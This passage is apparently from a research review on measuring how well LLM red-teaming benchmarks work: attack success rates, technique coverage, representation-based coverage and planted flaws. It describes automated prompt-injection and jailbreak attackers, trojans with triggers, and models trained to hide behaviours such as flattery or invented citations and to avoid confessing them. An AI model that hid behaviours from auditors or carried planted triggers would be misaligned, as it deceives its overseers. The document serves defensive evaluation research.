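PI-Guard lowered ASR the most on both benchmarks, but MELON removed the most vulnerabilities. A developer looking only at ASR on AgentDojo would conclude that MELON did almost nothing.

These ASRs are hard to interpret because ASPIRE chooses new tests in response to each defence. In AgentDojo's office suite, ASR rose from 35.4% to 47.7% when the researchers added Spotlighting. One of their explanations is that clear refusals helped the search abandon weak attacks early. If so, the higher ASR partly reflects better-chosen tests rather than a weaker agent.

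### Leaving out the weakest class

Damianakis and Psounis give a theoretical reason to measure coverage in their work on AutoPI, an automated attacker. They treat robustness as a worst-case property, since an attacker needs only one technique that works. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a model survives the best attacker restricted to class c. If an evaluation tests only the classes in a set S, chosen from the full set C, then:

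min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C

A model's worst-case robustness is its lowest robustness across all attack types. An evaluation that tests only some types therefore overstates it, unless they include the type the model resists least or one it resists equally poorly.

Model A shows how large the error can be. It resists 90% of P items, 20% of Q items and no R items. A benchmark with only P items would put its worst-case survival at 90%, and adding Q items would lower that estimate to 20%. Only a benchmark that includes R items would give the true figure of zero.

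An adaptive attacker doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In a Google DeepMind report that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker could also use that technique, but evidently hadn't exhausted it.

The argument supports reporting a separate ASR for every class. Technique coverage is only a rough substitute, because it gives a technique that breaks one scenario in a thousand the same weight as one that breaks nearly all of them. A developer who wants to predict losses from ordinary criminals may care more about the techniques those criminals commonly use than about the model's weakest point.

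### Comparing attackers with the same labels

For each scenario, AutoPI has a language model write one attack for each sub-technique in *SoK: PIAtlas*, then revise the failed attacks using a judge's feedback. Damianakis and Psounis compared this method with a version of AutoPI that only refines AgentDojo's standard attack. They also compared it with three other automated attackers. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the test, CtH trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo has a language model optimise attacks against the target.

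To compare their variety fairly, the researchers labelled the first successful attack on each scenario. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 read each text without knowing which attacker had produced it, and a technique counted if at least two of the calls identified it. These are the results on AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target:

| Attacker | ASR | Techniques covered, of 34 | Average techniques in 98 successes |
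|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, unchanged | 24.6% | 5 | 5.0 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% | 21 | 18.9 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 73.6% | 31 | 22.9 |
| PIMiner | 81.7% | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | 86.9% | 20 | 14.9 |
| CtH | 96.9% | 21 | 16.5 |

The attack success rates come from the three suites that every attacker could run, with budgets set by the amount of compute used. The coverage figures come from longer runs of each attacker on every suite it supports.

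CtH broke almost every scenario but covered only 21 techniques, and over 99% of its successes used the same one. The full sweep had a much lower ASR but covered 31 techniques. The last column matters because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. At 98 successes each, the sweep led PIMiner by only 2.5 techniques. PIMiner then gained fewer than two more techniques from several hundred further successes, while the sweep gained eight more.

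Variety is useful partly because developers train models on successful attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which adding attacks to a model's training data raised its ASR on an unfamiliar attack family from 25.7% to 30.7%. The added attacks clustered on two templates. Damianakis and Psounis haven't yet tested whether training on AutoPI's attacks makes a model more robust than training on CtH's.

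### Attackers that lose variety during training

Rewarding an attacker only for success can make its attacks less varied over time. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other, and the attacker settled on a narrow set of framings. Common remedies, which encourage more varied wording, did little to restore varied strategies. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies directly. They also suspect that the narrow attacks explain why the defender struggled with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

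In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) reproduced the effect in three training runs with small open models. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals. Tava turned the attacks into vectors, measured the average distance between attacks on the same goal, and divided that average by the untrained attacker's.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
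|---|---|---|---|
| First-try success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-try success after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Variety retained | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Variety retained, similar lengths compared | 71% | 68% | 72% |

The table includes the last row because attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to have more similar vectors. Length therefore explains some of the loss of variety, but probably not all. Variety rose at first in two of the runs, so a researcher who had stopped after a few updates would have reported the opposite result.

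Distance and category labels gave different results when used to measure the loss of variety. By the end of run 1, 79% of successful attacks belonged to a single strategy family out of seven. In run 3, four families each had between 17% and 32%, yet the attacks had lost as much variety by distance as in run 1. An attacker can evidently keep using several strategies while its attacks within each one become more similar.

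Tava ended training early after seeing intermediate results, so the reported uncertainty is probably too small. The study also had no comparison group to show whether the changing defender caused the narrowing. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), added one. Updating the defender delayed the loss of variety, but by iteration 24 the groups had converged.

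### Coverage of a developer's own claims

Testers can start from what the developer says the model will do, rather than from a list of attack techniques, much as software testers derive tests from a program's specification. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) did this in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* with a method called LEST. They took safety claims from the system cards (published safety documentation) of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then checked which of those claims an existing benchmark, SORRY-Bench, tests.

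The researchers found 56 claims about self-harm, violent content and bias. Only 29 could be tested by sending prompts. Most of the others described internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat. Three researchers then compared the testable claims with 97 SORRY-Bench prompts on the same subjects. A prompt counted as covering a claim only if at least two of them agreed that the model's answer would be evidence about the claim. The benchmark covered 17 of the 29 claims (59%) and missed the other 12, even though it had prompts in the same harm categories.

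Refusal is also the right answer for only some claims. One system card says models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so a harmful answer would be consistent with that claim. The benchmark covered nine of the 11 claims that a harmful answer could contradict.

Both models refused over 95% of the original prompts. Moshood and colleagues then generated 1,836 variations, and automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but complied with a variation. People checked these cases and confirmed only 19. In many of the others, the variation no longer asked for the same harmful thing, or the model hadn't really complied. The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine covered claims.

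One of those six is debatable because the claim that Claude doesn't produce unfair or stereotyped outputs came from a passage about a multiple-choice bias test, and the counterexample was a list of slurs. The researchers also agreed only moderately on which claims a harmful answer could contradict.

With specification coverage, developers can't easily dismiss a failure as irrelevant, since it contradicts their own documentation. But developers also decide what to claim. All 25 claims from GPT-5.5's system card concerned violent or harmful content, so a benchmark could cover every one without testing for bias. Moshood and colleagues separate claims that are "not covered" from those with "no counterexample observed". Technique coverage should likewise separate techniques that nobody tried from those that were tried and failed.

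### Problems with coverage scores

Every coverage score depends on a list of techniques that somebody chose. This matters especially for AutoPI, which writes its attacks from the same list that Damianakis and Psounis use to score them. They therefore also represented the attacks as vectors and measured the distances between them, which doesn't involve the list. Across all scenarios, AutoPI's sweep was as varied as PIMiner or slightly more varied with one method of making the vectors, and less varied with another. On the scenarios that the standard attack didn't break, the sweep was more varied with both methods. AutoPI's attacks probably are more varied, but the gap of 31 techniques to 22 may exaggerate the difference.

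Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that another list would give other values, and that coverage will fall as researchers add new techniques to theirs.

A single success may also be luck or a judge's mistake. Suppose a model resists a technique completely, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes. After 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Requiring three successes would cut the chance of wrongly counting the technique as covered to 32%. Under either rule, more attempts make this error more likely unless somebody checks the successes.

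Moshood and colleagues' results suggest that judges' mistakes can matter more than luck. When they reran the variations that had produced the 312 flagged cases, the models' answers again counted as compliant about 80% of the time. Yet human checking confirmed only 6% of the original cases, so a result can be repeatable and still wrong. AgentDojo's programmed checks should be more reliable. A rare success still matters if it is genuine, because a real attacker can keep trying.

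Small samples are harder to deal with. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's sweep covered five of the six technique classes and CtH covered four. But each attacker succeeded only four to six times, so one more success could have changed the ranking.

If attack categories are broad, a benchmark can cover all of them quickly, and coverage then stops distinguishing between benchmarks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted a category as covered if at least one finding in it scored above a threshold, and its 47 findings covered all six categories. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered all nine of its risk categories and all 12 attack strategies within the first 500 successes.

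Measuring coverage in finer units can reveal differences that broader categories miss. AutoRedClaw's nine risks and 12 strategies make 108 possible pairs. At the same point, the system had covered more than 95 pairs in tests that began with malicious instructions already stored in the agent's files, but only a little over 65 in tests of whether an attacker could store them there. In AutoPI's results, PIMiner, CtH and AutoPI's sweep all covered all six classes, but they covered 48, 38 and 78 of the 132 sub-techniques, respectively. But if the units are too fine, small variations start to count as new techniques.

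Finally, anyone who knows how a score is calculated can optimize for it. Damianakis and Psounis cite earlier work in which attackers raised vector-based diversity scores by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. They argue that technique coverage is harder to game because such edits don't change the technique label.

But technique coverage can also be inflated. A benchmark builder could include just one easy item per technique. An attacker could combine many techniques in each attack and get credit for all of them, even if only one made the attack succeed. On another benchmark, IPI Arena, PIMiner's attacks had five technique labels on average, while those from AutoPI's sweep had fewer than two. In samples of eight successful attacks, PIMiner covered an average of 16.9 techniques, compared with 8.8 for the sweep.

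Entropy would be low if a builder added only a single easy item per technique, as in the set with 97, 1, 1 and 1 successes. But the builder could then raise it to a perfect 1.00 by deleting 96 of the 97 successes. Publishing the number of attempts and successes for every technique would let readers detect both tricks.

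## Can coverage be measured inside the model?

A coverage score based on a list of attack techniques depends on who wrote the list. Code coverage avoids this because its units, such as lines and branches, come from the program itself. Researchers have looked for similar units inside neural networks. They first counted neurons, and more recently have tried to find patterns of internal activity that correspond to kinds of harm.

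### Neuron coverage

A neural network is made of layers of neurons, each of which combines numbers from the previous layer into one output. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, counted a neuron as covered if its output exceeded a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / N

Here T is the set of test inputs, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, t is the threshold and N is the total number of neurons. If a test set activates five neurons in a network of eight, its coverage is 62.5%.

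The analogy with code coverage compares neurons to program statements, since each transforms the results of earlier ones. A bug stays hidden if the tests never run the faulty line, and Pei and colleagues argued that mistakes in a network can stay hidden in a similar way. They imagined a network that tells faces from cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. It might mistake a clown for a car, but few ordinary test photos would activate both neurons at once.

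Ordinary code coverage can't detect this kind of gap. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran every line of code in all fifteen networks they tested, while neuron coverage never exceeded 34%. But their example also shows a weakness in neuron coverage. A photo of a pale face and a photo of a red car would cover both neurons, so a tester could reach full coverage without trying the clown. Branch coverage missed the negative delivery fee for the same reason.

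DeepXplore also generates tests by altering an input until several similar networks disagree about it. It can give extra weight to changes that activate new neurons. In three experiments on handwritten digits, this extra weight produced larger changes to the images but fewer disagreements (776 instead of 871 in the first). Pei and colleagues accepted fewer disagreements because many can share one root cause.

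### The case against counting neurons

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that tests with high neuron coverage probably exposed errors because they searched for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail, rather than because of the coverage itself. Adversarial examples turned up throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide into small regions, while natural inputs were sparse there. A search aimed at errors could therefore find many of them whatever the coverage.

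Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the link between neuron coverage and ASR. They added a term that rewarded activating more neurons to two standard attacks on image networks. They varied the term's weight and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for eight networks. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and ASR, one for each combination of network, attack and activation threshold.

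Only two of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, both from the same network and attack, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural. The average ASR was 65% when the attacks ignored coverage and 35% when coverage had the most weight.

This is good evidence that raising neuron coverage is a poor way to generate failures, but weaker evidence about faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured defect detection by ASR, so a suite with fewer but more varied failures would score worse. The design may also explain part of the decline, since an attack that has to activate more neurons has less freedom to cause errors. They claim only that testers shouldn't make neuron coverage their objective, not that it is useless.

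Neuron coverage has similar problems in language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly, then altered letters or words to make two more sets. The changes in one set caused errors, as when "medicine" became "medicwne" in a question, while similar changes in the other left the model's answer the same. Across seven coverage criteria, the error-causing inputs raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the other altered inputs did.

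The criteria were better at measuring variety. Coverage generally rose when the inputs were more spread out (in 26 of 33 configurations) or more evenly divided between categories (in 30 of 33). But plain neuron coverage can reach its maximum, after which more tests can't raise the score. At a low threshold, the original 5,000 inputs already covered every neuron in BERT, an older language model.

Neural Coverage (NLC), a newer criterion, avoids thresholds by measuring how much neurons' outputs vary, and vary together, across a test suite. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that NLC, like ASR, is not monotonic, so adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although no tests were removed. NLC's developers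 proposed ignoring tests that lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found that reordering them could lower the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

### How RACC works

Most of a language model's neurons have little to do with safety, so a change of subject or style can raise neuron coverage without testing anything relevant. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to measure only the activity that matters for safety. The name stands for Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria, and the method has four steps:

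1. Choose about 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm to be tested. This is the calibration set.
2. Run these prompts through the model and record its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that it passes from layer to layer. Wei and colleagues use layers 15 to 18 of 32.
3. Treat each hidden state as a point in space and find the 64 directions along which the points differ most. The standard technique for this is principal component analysis. Wei and colleagues treat each direction as a safety concept.
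4. Run the test suite through the model, measure how far each prompt lies along each direction, and calculate coverage from the results.

For a prompt x with hidden state h(x), the activation of concept j is:

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ₀)

where vⱼ is the direction and μ₀ is the average hidden state of the calibration prompts. RACC has six criteria, three for single concepts and three for combinations. The simplest in the first group is Safety Feature Coverage (SFC), the share of concepts that at least one prompt activates strongly:

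SFC = |{j : fⱼ(x) > ε for at least one x in T}| / n

Pairwise Concept Coverage (PCC) is the share of concept pairs that a single prompt activates together:

PCC = |{(i, j) : fᵢ(x) > ε and fⱼ(x) > ε for at least one x in T}| / [n(n − 1)/2]

Here n is the number of concepts, usually 64, which gives 2,016 pairs. The threshold ε is 5 for SFC and 2.5 for PCC.

Suppose there are only four concepts and both criteria use the same threshold. One prompt activates concepts 1 and 2, and another activates only concept 3. SFC is 3/4 and PCC is 1/6. Adding a prompt that activates 1 and 3 together leaves SFC unchanged but raises PCC to 2/6. PCC would therefore reward a tester for finding a new combination of concepts that earlier prompts had already activated separately.

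The other four criteria measure how many concepts rank among the two strongest in at least one prompt, how many levels of intensity the suite reaches for each concept, how many clusters of similar prompts contain a test prompt, and how many contain one far from the cluster's centre.

### Three principles and the suites that test them

Wei and colleagues set three principles for a safety coverage score. Successful jailbreaks should raise it, but harmless prompts and rewordings of prompts already in the suite shouldn't.

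To check these principles, the researchers started with a suite of ordinary harmful requests and made four larger suites of equal size. Each added a different kind of prompt: successful jailbreaks, more ordinary harmful requests, paraphrases of existing requests, or harmless instructions. Under the principles, jailbreaks should raise coverage most and ordinary harmful requests second, while paraphrases and harmless instructions should barely change it.

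They did this for three models and two collections of harmful requests, SorryBench and ORBench. For comparison, they used five neuron-level criteria, including plain neuron coverage and NLC. The table gives the average change in coverage from the plain suite:

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |
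| Ordinary harmful requests | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Paraphrases | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Harmless instructions | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |

The contrast is clearest in the last row, where adding harmless instructions raised the neuron-level average more than any other addition did but hardly changed RACC's. When Wei and colleagues replaced some of the SorryBench prompts with harmless ones, keeping the suite the same size, RACC fell by 4.90% and the neuron-level average rose by 16.76%.

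However, the neuron-level average hides large differences between the five criteria. Plain neuron coverage rose by only 0.56% when harmless instructions were added to SorryBench, because it was already at about 99%. Most of the 21.56% comes from criteria that count patterns or levels of activity. One of them counts distinct patterns of the most active neurons. On the model Qwen, it rose by exactly 25% whichever kind of prompt was added, so it was apparently just counting prompts.

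RACC scores also rise with variety. With the suite fixed at 100 prompts, the average score was 21% higher for five categories of harm than for two, and 52% higher for ten. The neuron-level average barely changed.

Wei and colleagues then used RACC to pick useful prompts from a pool in which half were paraphrases or harmless. At the halfway point on SorryBench, RACC scored 70% for useful prompts, compared with 25% for the neuron-level criteria and an expected 50% for random selection. A developer with a large, messy pool of prompts could already use RACC to filter it.

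### Does RACC reward successful jailbreaks?

The evidence for the third principle is much weaker. On SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised average SFC by 5.01%, slightly less than the 5.18% from ordinary harmful requests. On Vicuna, jailbreaks raised SFC by 4.59% and ordinary harmful requests by 9.51%, but on the other two models, jailbreaks raised it more than ordinary harmful requests did.

Wei and colleagues also varied the thresholds and other settings on Vicuna. Their tables allow 36 comparisons, across six criteria, two datasets and three fixed values for each setting. Ordinary requests raised coverage more than jailbreaks in 29 of them, jailbreaks raised it more in four, and three were ties. These results mostly contradict their statement that jailbreaks consistently raised coverage more.

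Chance may explain some of the inconsistency. Three of the experiments include Vicuna on SorryBench with the default settings, and RACC's average was higher for jailbreaks than for ordinary requests by 0.01, 0.29 and 4.44 percentage points. These runs differ by as much as many of the effects in the tables, which have no error bars.

It's also debatable whether coverage should reward successful attacks at all, because a score that rises when attacks work shares some of ASR's problems. Kim and colleagues raise a similar objection to the experiments behind NLC. Its developers assumed that more diverse suites must have higher coverage, and they judged coverage criteria by whether the results matched that assumption. RACC's main tests likewise rely on an order that its developers chose in advance, and they don't show that suites with higher RACC scores find more distinct faults. Wei and colleagues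 acknowledge that constructed suites may not capture everything that goes wrong in a real safety audit.

### What the directions represent

The calibration set contains only harmful prompts, and step 3 subtracts their average, so the 64 directions describe how harmful prompts differ from each other rather than how they differ from harmless ones. Some of those differences may be in wording. Wei and colleagues label one direction "violence/weapons" and another "sexual content", but both example prompts for the first begin "How to make a", and both for the second begin "Explain the concept of".

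This may be why some prompts score highly without being harmful. In one case study, the prompt that added the most to PCC was a question about protecting user data from hackers. It activated 24 concepts at once and so covered 276 pairs of concepts.

*Less is Enough* (2026) counts a different unit, the features found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method is meant for generating varied training data, though, and it is an open question whether its features would work better for safety testing.

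RACC also can't properly credit kinds of harm that are missing from its calibration set. Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two categories of harm, then scored suites that each covered two categories. The average score was 25% lower when neither category matched the calibration set than when both did. This supports their claim that RACC measures the concepts it was given, but it also means that a benchmark covering a new kind of harm could score worse than one that repeats familiar ones. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) makes a related objection to neuron coverage, that a high score may only mean the tests share the training data's biases.

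The calibration prompts are also direct requests sorted by harm, so RACC may be a poor measure of how well a suite covers attack techniques. A suite that tests ten harms with only one technique could still score well.

### Larger models and other settings

The main experiments use Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, all older open models with about 7 billion parameters. To address concerns that the results might not generalise, Wei and colleagues repeated the experiments on a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. On SorryBench, jailbreaks raised RACC's average by 5.88%, ordinary requests by 3.25% and harmless instructions by 0.14%. On ORBench, jailbreaks and ordinary requests raised it by almost the same amount, 5.14% and 5.04%.

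They also tried smaller calibration sets. With only ten prompts, ordinary requests raised coverage more than jailbreaks did, but with 20 or more, jailbreaks raised it more, as expected. The order of the averages also stayed the same with between 16 and 128 directions, and the results were broadly similar across the four layers.

Fixed thresholds may work poorly on other models. On Qwen, the plain SorryBench suite already scored 0.99 on SFC and 1.00 on PCC, so these criteria had almost no room to rise, as with plain neuron coverage. Wei and colleagues propose a version that sets its thresholds automatically from the calibration data, but they report its results only for Vicuna.

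The paper leaves open whether RACC works on much larger models. RACC also needs access to hidden states, which companies don't provide for most leading commercial models. Developers could run it on their own models, but outside testers would have to use an open model instead. A suite's coverage can differ greatly between models: the same plain suite scored 0.99 on SFC with Qwen and 0.49 with Llama 2.

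## Can planted flaws show what a benchmark misses?

If a benchmark exposes three vulnerabilities in a model, developers can't tell whether it found most of them or almost none, because nobody knows how many the model has. ASR doesn't help, since it divides by the number of goals in the benchmark, and technique coverage divides by the length of a list that somebody wrote. Testers can get a better denominator by planting flaws themselves and counting how many the tests find:

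recall = planted flaws found / flaws planted

Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (2020) mention in *Vulnerability Forecasting* that companies can inject vulnerabilities into software and measure how quickly security testers find them. Mutation analysis evaluates test suites in a similar way, by planting faults in code and checking whether the tests catch them. Researchers also use planted bugs to compare fuzzers.

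### Planted and restored bugs in software

LAVA automatically adds memory bugs to C programs. Each bug triggers only if certain input bytes have a chosen value or fall within a chosen range. In an early trial, a fuzzer found none of the 12 bugs that required one exact value, but it found 9 of the 12 that any of about 268 million values would trigger. Recall, the share of planted bugs found, therefore depends on how hard the bugs are to find as well as on how good the search is.

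LAVA's bugs may also be easier than natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) points out that modern fuzzers commonly find them while natural bugs remain undiscovered.

Magma, a benchmark for fuzzers, uses real bugs instead. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Magma*, describe how its developers look up the fix for a known bug and undo that fix in a recent version of the program. They also add a small check that records when a fuzzer reaches the faulty code and when it triggers the bug. The latest version has 127 bugs, and three fuzzers each searched for them for 24 hours:

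| Fuzzer | Bugs triggered | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 40 | 31% |
| Honggfuzz | 28 | 22% |
| libFuzzer | 10 | 8% |
| All three together | 43 | 34% |

Together, the fuzzers reached 77 bugs but triggered only 43. In the other 34 cases, they ran the faulty code without creating the conditions that make it fail. A red-teaming benchmark can miss a flaw in the same way if it includes a technique but uses it too clumsily to work.

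Restored bugs also need upkeep. When Hazimeh and colleagues updated Magma in 2025, 57 of its 138 bugs no longer applied because the surrounding code had changed. Flaws planted in a language model would need similar work each time developers replaced the model.

### Mutated neural networks

In *DeepMutation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) planted flaws in image classifiers in two ways. They changed the training data or the training program, for example by mislabelling some images or removing a layer, and then retrained. They also edited trained networks directly, for example by adding noise to the weights or blocking neurons. They used ordinary labelled images as the tests.

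The usual mutation score didn't work well, because a large set of images nearly always includes at least one that a given mutant gets wrong. Almost any test set would then score close to 100%. Ma and colleagues therefore counted each class of image separately, so a mutant of a network that reads digits could be detected up to ten times, once for each digit:

mutation score = (sum over mutants of classes with a detected error) / (mutants × classes)

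Samples with a balanced mix of classes always scored higher than samples of the same size dominated by one class. For mutants made by editing trained networks, the published results for each class add up to scores of 85%, 56% and 90% on three networks. A simple count would have the same problem in a red-teaming benchmark with hundreds of items, since at least one attack will probably succeed against almost any weakened model.

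*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) bases its planted changes on studies of real mistakes in deep learning. The researchers defined 35 kinds of change and built 24 of them into a tool that applies them before training. Because training is partly random, two copies of the same network can behave differently, so they trained the original and each changed version 20 times. They counted a change as detected only if the difference in accuracy was statistically significant and not small.

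DeepCrime also measures how large a flaw has to be before the tests detect it. Suppose the tool plants a flaw by deleting up to 99% of the training data. Testing the model on the training images detects any deletion above 5%, but testing it on the test images detects only deletions above 25%. The test set's score is (99 − 25) / (99 − 5), or 79%. Red-teaming researchers could similarly plant one weakness at several strengths and look for the mildest version that a benchmark detects.

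### Trojans with known triggers

A trojan is a planted rule that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever the input contains a trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier by altering a small share of its training images. One trojan made the network tend to label photos containing a fork as cicadas.

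The researchers then tested nine tools that generate images meant to reveal what triggers a given answer. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No tool helped people pick the right trigger more than half the time on average. None worked reliably on the four trojans triggered by an image's overall style, such as a wood-grain texture, and an average across all 12 trojans would hide that weakness.

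A 2023 competition showed that an attack can succeed without finding the planted flaw. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the competition, in which the organisers planted triggers that made a language model produce 100 malicious texts. Entrants knew the texts and had to work out the triggers. The organisers scored how often an entrant's triggers produced the right text, which is a kind of attack success rate, and how closely those triggers resembled the planted ones, which they called recall.

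*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best recall of about 0.17, barely above the 0.14 for random guesses, although attack success was far higher. Entrants had mostly found other ways to produce the same texts. This recall measures similarity in wording, so it may understate what entrants found if a differently worded trigger exploited the same fault. Still, researchers who plant a weakness in a model should run the same attacks on the original model to check that the attacks succeeded because of the weakness.

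### Models trained to hide a behaviour

Auditors of language models look for unwanted behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. In one 2025 exercise, three of four human teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. But there was only one flaw to find, so the exercise couldn't show what share of flaws such teams would miss.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models for this purpose, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave four models for each behaviour.

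The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language-model judge counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The agent had 16 runs on each model with each set of tools:

| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
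| Chat, plus a second model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Petri's reports lowered the agent's average detection rate but helped it find some behaviours. With the reports, the agent detected a model's deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it detected an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. Red-teaming benchmarks with similar recall could also miss different flaws, so researchers should report which flaws each benchmark found.

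These figures are generous because the test allows ten guesses and doesn't penalise wrong ones. A full evaluation would also count false alarms, but that is difficult here because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the base model's existing quirks. A guess that doesn't match the planted behaviour may still describe one of those quirks.

### Ten weakened models

No published study appears to have measured a standard red-teaming benchmark's recall on planted flaws. *TamperBench* (2026) comes close by running safety benchmarks on deliberately tampered models, but it doesn't measure recall. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents a fixed set of security challenges and found that leading models solved an average of 49% of those involving prompt injection. This measures how well the agents attack. Measuring a benchmark's recall would instead require running a fixed set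 of attacks on many models with known flaws.

Suppose a researcher starts with a model that resists ten known attack techniques and makes ten variants, each retrained to be weak against a different technique. The benchmark has 100 items and uses six of the techniques. Two of its items succeed against the original model. Retraining the original without planting a flaw changes that number by one or two, so the researcher counts a variant as detected only if at least five more items succeed against it than against the original.

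| Variant weakened against | Items using that technique | Items that succeed | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique 1 | 50 | 45 | Yes |
| Technique 2 | 20 | 18 | Yes |
| Technique 3 | 12 | 11 | Yes |
| Technique 4 | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| Technique 5 | 5 | 3 | No |
| Technique 6 | 3 | 2 | No |
| Techniques 7 to 10 (four variants) | 0 | 2 each | No |

The benchmark detects four of the ten variants, so its recall is 40%. It could still have a high ASR. Suppose an older, unmodified model is weak against techniques 1 to 4, and 90 of the 92 items that use them succeed. The ASR on that model is 90% even if all the other items fail.

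A second benchmark with ten items for each technique might detect all ten variants. But on the older model, only 40 of its 100 items would use a technique that works, so its ASR could not exceed 40%. The second benchmark would rank far below the first by ASR but above it by recall.

The results also show that the builders need items for techniques 7 to 10, and better or more items for techniques 5 and 6.

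Ten variants give only a rough estimate. Even if the ten techniques were a random sample of all those that matter, a recall of 4 out of 10 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 69%. The researcher also has to check each variant with separate attacks, because retraining can have side effects. If the variant for technique 8 also became weak against technique 1, the benchmark would seem to detect a flaw it never tested for.

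### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Recall on planted flaws is useful only if benchmarks that find them also find natural ones, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so the trojan may be much easier to find than a real bug. Sheshadri and colleagues have a similar concern about their models, because training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas natural problems may be more spread out. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) notes that DeepCrime plants one change at a time, while a real fault may combine several.

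The result can also depend on what the person or model planting the flaws knows. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, asked language models to plant subtle bugs in short programs. When the models could see the existing tests, 87.7% of their attempts produced a real bug that those tests missed, compared with 12.2% when they couldn't. The same tests would therefore look far worse against bugs planted by models that had seen them. Whoever plants flaws for a red-teaming benchmark should do so without seeing its items.

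The benchmark's builders shouldn't see the planted flaws either. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how trojan detectors easily overfitted to their training examples and then struggled with other kinds of trojan.

A planted flaw can be useful even if it looks unnatural, as long as the tests that expose it also tend to expose natural flaws. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) used 86 real bugs in deep learning systems to measure how likely an input that exposed a planted flaw, or mutant, was to expose the real bug too. The median was about 0.60 for the most realistic kinds of change, which were made before training. The best edits to trained networks reached about 0.50. Some of this overlap is probably chance, because a bug that spoils half of a network's answers will share many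 failures with any mutant.

These results support planting flaws through the training data, even though retraining takes much more compute than editing a finished network. A developer could leave out the safety examples that fixed a known jailbreak and retrain the model. This would restore a natural weakness, much as Magma restores a real bug.

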